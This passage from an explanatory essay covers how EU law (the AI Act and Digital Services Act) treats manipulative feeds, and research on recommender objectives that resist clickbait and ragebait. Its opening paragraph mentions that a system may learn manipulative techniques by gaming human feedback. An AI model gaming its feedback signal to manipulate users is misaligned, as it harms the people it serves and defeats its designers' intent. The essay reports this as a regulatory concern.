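The Act takes a position on two of the philosophical disputes. A company need not have aimed to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 add that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody designed, for example by gaming human feedback. The Act's introductory text also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so Marianne's awareness would not rule out a violation. It also says that common and lawful advertising practices aren't manipulative in themselves.

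Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet in the four cases. The mosaic and the documentary left the reader better off by her own account. The water-pipe article wasted a minute of her time. A single taunt spoiled her evening at most, which is very unlikely to be enough. A feed that kept provoking the same person for months might qualify if somebody could show it had seriously damaged her mental health and that she would otherwise have behaved differently. Experiments on removing hostile or toxic posts have had conflicting results, which suggests this would be difficult to show.

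Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has a lower threshold and doesn't require proof of harm. It has applied to online platforms generally since February 17, 2024, with an exemption for small companies. Platforms may not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article's examples concern the design of choices, such as repeated pop-ups and subscriptions that are harder to cancel than to start. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found the site's blue "verified" checkmark deceptive.

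Article 25 applies less clearly to the order of posts. A regulator could argue that ranking is part of how a platform operates its interface. The documentary would then be a plausible target if the app started it automatically at an hour when the viewer rarely stops, even though she later approved. The taunt would be a harder case, because the regulator would have to show that placing one post above another impaired a decision. The publisher is mainly responsible for the water-pipe headline, and the mosaic headline does not deceive anyone.

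Article 25 also excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. A misleading headline that a business uses to attract consumers may fall under the consumer rules instead.

The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including their recommender systems. This duty is better suited to the taunt than either ban is, because a regulator can examine a pattern across millions of users without proving that one post manipulated one reader. The Commission relied on this duty in February 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It cited features including endless scrolling, automatic playback and the highly personalised recommender.

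## Can an objective be designed that does not reward exploitation?

A news app can show a reader either a plain headline or bait. People click the plain headline 5% of the time, and 80% of those who click are glad they did. They click the bait 8% of the time, but only 30% of those who click are glad. (All of these numbers are invented.) An app that counts clicks favours the bait, by 0.08 to 0.05. An app that counts *endorsed clicks*, meaning clicks that people are glad of, favours the plain headline:

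Plain: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040

Bait: 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024

The app has not lengthened its horizon to get this result, because both numbers concern only the current headline.

Exploiting curiosity can still raise the new score. Suppose an editor makes the plain headline more mysterious without changing the article. Now 8% of people click, and 55% of them are glad they did. Out of every 100 people who see the headline, 4.4 are glad they clicked, up from 4, so the mysterious version scores higher. But the number who regret clicking has risen from 1 to 3.6. If the app subtracts regretted clicks from endorsed ones, the plain version scores 3 and the mysterious one 0.8. Extra curiosity then raises the score only if it brings in more people who are glad they clicked than people who regret it.

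Either score requires the app to find out who is glad, but few people answer surveys. If 1 in 100 clickers answers, an article shown 10,000 times at a 5% click rate gets 500 clicks and five answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports very low engagement with weekly surveys on POPROX, a news recommender for research, even though the team kept them short.

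A company can survey a few users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that the system asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how well a video matches their interests. Meta reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction, and lists sparse data and bias among the remaining problems. According to Social Media Today, Meta's figure for how well recommendations match people's true interests rose from 48.3% before the surveys to more than 70% after.

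The wording of the question matters. Someone who follows politics closely may answer that an infuriating taunt matches her interests perfectly, and still wish she hadn't seen it. Asking whether she is glad she saw it would detect her regret, but it would also reward whatever makes people feel glad at that moment, including flattery.

### Subtracting the pull of the preview

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, tried to correct for bait using clicks alone. They separate what people see before clicking, such as the title and cover image, from the content itself. Their model learns two numbers for each person and item. One is an item score, based on everything about the item, and the other is the pull of the preview, between 0 and 1. Multiplying them gives the predicted tendency to click. The researchers then subtract what the same preview would earn if the rest of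 the item were merely average for that person:

corrected score = (item score × pull) − (average item score × pull)

Suppose the average item score is 1 (the numbers in the table are invented):

| Item | Item score | Pull of the preview | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.18 |
| Plain | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

The corrected score equals (item score − average) × pull, so an attractive preview still helps an item that is better than average but hurts one that is worse. This is similar to applying the path-specific method within a single step, with the preview as a proxy for the curiosity that a click log doesn't record.

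Wang and colleagues tested the correction on old records from TikTok and from Adressa, a news-reading dataset. They counted a TikTok click as satisfied if the viewer liked, saved or finished the video, and counted a news click as satisfied if the reader stayed more than 30 seconds. More than 60% of the TikTok videos satisfied fewer than half of the people who clicked. They hid some satisfied clicks and checked how highly each method ranked them, using a standard measure that gives more credit for places near the top. The correction improved this measure by 11% on TikTok and 7% on the news data.

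These are relative gains on small numbers. Of the ten videos that the system ranked highest for each TikTok user, the share that matched a hidden satisfied click rose from 2.56% to 2.69%. A simpler method took the ordinary system's top 20 videos and moved up those with a high ratio of satisfied clicks to all clicks. It did almost as well on the TikTok data, scoring 0.0367 on the ranking measure compared with 0.0370 for the correction. The correction had a clearer lead on the news data. Training only on satisfied clicks made the TikTok results worse than no correction, probably because it threw away 61% of the clicks.

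Nobody has shown that people liked the corrected recommendations better, since the test only replayed old records. An angry viewer may also finish a video, so the test could count ragebait as satisfying. The item score also comes from clicks, which people make before they see the content. A misleading video on a popular topic could therefore keep a high item score even if everyone who opens it is disappointed.

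The method needs a clear distinction between preview and content, which a feed that autoplays videos doesn't have. Creators could also get around it by moving the bait from the title into features that the model treats as content.

### Separating temptation from value

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives each item two values for each person, *enrichment* (what she gets out of it) and *temptation* (its immediate appeal). She chooses the option with the highest weighted mixture of the two, and she can always choose something outside the platform. Her ratings are also a mixture, but the researchers assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, because people reflect more when they rate.

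Recommending whatever is most enriching doesn't work, because people may ignore it. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. The system therefore aims for the enrichment that people actually end up with, on or off the platform:

expected enrichment = P(she picks it) × its enrichment + P(she doesn't) × enrichment of what she does instead

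In this invented example, the person would otherwise either scroll through another app (worth 1) or study for an exam (worth 6). For simplicity, her chance of picking each item is the same in both cases.

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Chance she picks it | Result if she would scroll | Result if she would study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding documentary | 8 | 10% | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 60% | 3.40 | 5.40 |
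| Cat videos | 1.5 | 90% | 1.45 | 1.95 |

The system recommends the scroller the science show, which is tempting enough to compete with the other app. It recommends the documentary to the student, who will probably ignore it and go back to her books. As with Wang and colleagues' correction, temptation raises an item's score only if the item is better than a baseline, which here is what the person would otherwise do.

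Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing the best item for the current round is also the best policy over any number of rounds, if the system has all the values and probabilities. Their model assumes that nobody consumes the same item twice and that tastes stay fixed. Under these assumptions, a short horizon does no harm because the system maximizes enrichment instead of the immediate response.

The evidence comes from simulations. In one, with 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, the method beat recommendations based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the outside options were worse than the platform's items, even click-based recommendations did better than purely enriching ones, because they kept people away from those options. A second simulation used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation did not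 affect ratings. The simulated users in both behave according to the model, so the results can't show whether real people do.

A platform would need ratings, a record of what it offered each time, and surveys about what people do elsewhere. It would also have to accept sending some people away. An obvious way to manipulate the method is to undervalue outside activities. If the company valued studying at 1 instead of 6, the system would offer the student the science show. The method also suits YouTube or Netflix better than X, where people see a short post before they can decide whether to choose it.

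### Ranking by values that users choose

Another approach leaves reactions out of the final ranking. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, as did the audit of X's feed. A language model scores how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The system multiplies each score by its weight and ranks posts by the sum. If a user sets caring to 1, power to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on power gets 4 − 1 = 3.

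The labels were reasonably good. They differed from the average human judgement by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for an individual human labeller.

In one experiment, the researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed sorted by a value that mattered to them. After filling in a questionnaire about their values, 141 American X users saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one sorted by such a value. They picked out the sorted feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised feeds sorted by caring 89.7% of the time, but did no better than chance on feeds sorted by avoiding upsetting others (47.1%).

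In the other experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. So people can see the effect of their choices, but less clearly when they combine several values.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the new feeds with X's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Across 188 feeds from people who could move every slider, tau averaged 0.06. Ignoring ties, this means that the two feeds put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order. X's feed was strong on pleasure and novelty, whereas the new feeds raised values such as caring and equality the most.

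The low correlation shows that the feeds were different, but a random shuffle would also give a correlation of about zero. People can also recognise a feed without preferring it. The experiments lasted a single session and did not test whether people felt better or would keep using the feed. Earlier, Twitter users judged individual tweets, and a feed based on their stated preferences was less angry, but that method needs an answer about every tweet.

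A furious reply can't raise a post's score in this system, but it can still help the post get into the "For You" feed, because the researchers reordered only posts that X had already selected. Authors could also tailor their posts to the language model. The taunt about library users accuses them of stealing, so the model might label it as support for obeying the law, and the system might then show it to people who value that. To use this system, a platform would have to run a language model on every post and persuade people to set their sliders.

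### Creators respond to the objective

If a new objective changes what gets shown, it also changes what people write, as Facebook's publishers demonstrated when comments began to count for more. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for recommendations and can invest in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. Tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement, but they make the content worse for readers, who leave if it is no longer worth their time. In a simple version,

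engagement = quality + tricks

reader's benefit = 1 + quality − tricks

A creator who invests nothing in quality can add one unit of tricks before readers leave, while a creator who invests two units in quality can add three. Good content therefore tends to contain more tricks, because readers put up with them for the sake of the quality.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in Milli and colleagues' survey of Twitter feeds, using likes as a measure of quality and the anger of a tweet's author as a measure of tricks. The correlation between the two was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality, since anger may attract them.

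In the simple version, if tricks cost nothing, creators ranked by engagement add them until the reader's benefit falls to zero. Under random recommendations, creators gain nothing from tricks or quality, so they provide neither and the reader's benefit is 1. Engagement ranking therefore leaves readers worse off than random recommendations. The proof assumes that all readers tolerate tricks equally. When tolerance varies, either system can be better for readers.

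In the model, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when readers differ greatly in tolerance, because engagement ranking then leads each creator to aim at one narrow group and invest little in quality. If readers are all alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement. Ranking by quality is difficult in practice because a platform can't observe quality directly, though Immorlica and colleagues suggest estimating it from occasional feedback.

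The researchers also find that making tricks harder to produce can lower the quality of what people read. Creators still need tricks to compete, so they put more effort into them and less into quality. The researchers conclude that publishing a ranking formula, as Twitter did, may help readers because creators no longer have to work out what the formula rewards. That conclusion assumes all readers are equally tolerant of tricks, and the result might differ on a platform where tolerance varies.

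### Removing items that promise too much

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, designed a system to discourage creators from exaggerating. In their model, each item has a fixed value to people who click on it, and its creator chooses how enticing to make the description, which sets the click rate. Creators want as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks too, but it also wants the click rate *s* to match the value *μ*:

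platform's benefit = s × μ − λ(s − μ)²

λ sets the penalty for a mismatch. With λ = 5, the ideal click rate is 1.1 times the value, so an item worth 0.8 should get clicks 88% of the time. The platform's benefit is then 0.67, compared with 0.60 if the creator exaggerates until everybody clicks.

Knowing each item's true value isn't enough to prevent this. If the platform always recommends the most valuable item, its creator has every reason to push the click rate to 100%. The system that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose therefore adds a threat:

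1. It recommends the item with the highest plausible value, given the results so far.
2. It records whether the person clicks and, if so, how much value she gets.
3. It permanently removes an item once the evidence shows that its click rate is too high or too low for its value.

Exaggerating now risks losing all future clicks. The researchers prove that the platform's total loss, compared with the ideal, grows roughly with the square root of the number of recommendations, so the average loss per recommendation shrinks over time.

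Creators can still exaggerate within the system's margin of error. The creator of the best item has the least room to do so, because the system shows that item often and measures it precisely. In simulations with four creators who adjusted their descriptions over 20 periods, the creator of the best item settled close to the ideal click rate, and the others exaggerated more. Under a standard learning system, all four stayed close to a 100% click rate.

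The design needs a trustworthy measure of value after the click. A booking site may get one from guests' reviews, but a news app mostly has dwell time and a few ratings, which creators could try to inflate. The model also assumes that each creator chooses a description once, at the start. On a real platform, a creator could repost a removed item under a new title, or click repeatedly on a rival's item to make it look like bait.

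### How far ahead users have to plan

Without a better objective, users can try to train the existing system by refusing what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how patient they would have to be. Take the listener from the earlier example, who wants calm music for work but gets distracting music that would hold her twice as long. If enough other listeners prefer the distracting music, the system will keep offering it unless she refuses. Refusing is worthwhile for her only if

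planning horizon > value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of distracting music)

Suppose calm music is worth 5 to her and distracting music is worth 4. If she refuses distracting music, she loses 4 now and gains 1 on each later recommendation, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead, counting the current one. If distracting music is worth 4.5, she has to look more than ten ahead. Tempting content that is nearly as good as what she wants is therefore the hardest to get rid of. A listener who doesn't plan that far will accept whatever the system offers, and the system will treat what she accepts as her taste.

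A small, deliberate signal can make this easier. Suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it takes her 0.5 units of effort. She can now press the button and still accept the distracting music just under half the time. Her initial loss falls from 4 to about 2.5, and the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

Under the model's assumptions, the listener knows what each kind of music is worth to her and the system correctly interprets her behaviour. Real users would have to guess how much one tap changes their feed. Organised groups could also easily use the button to suppress something they dislike.
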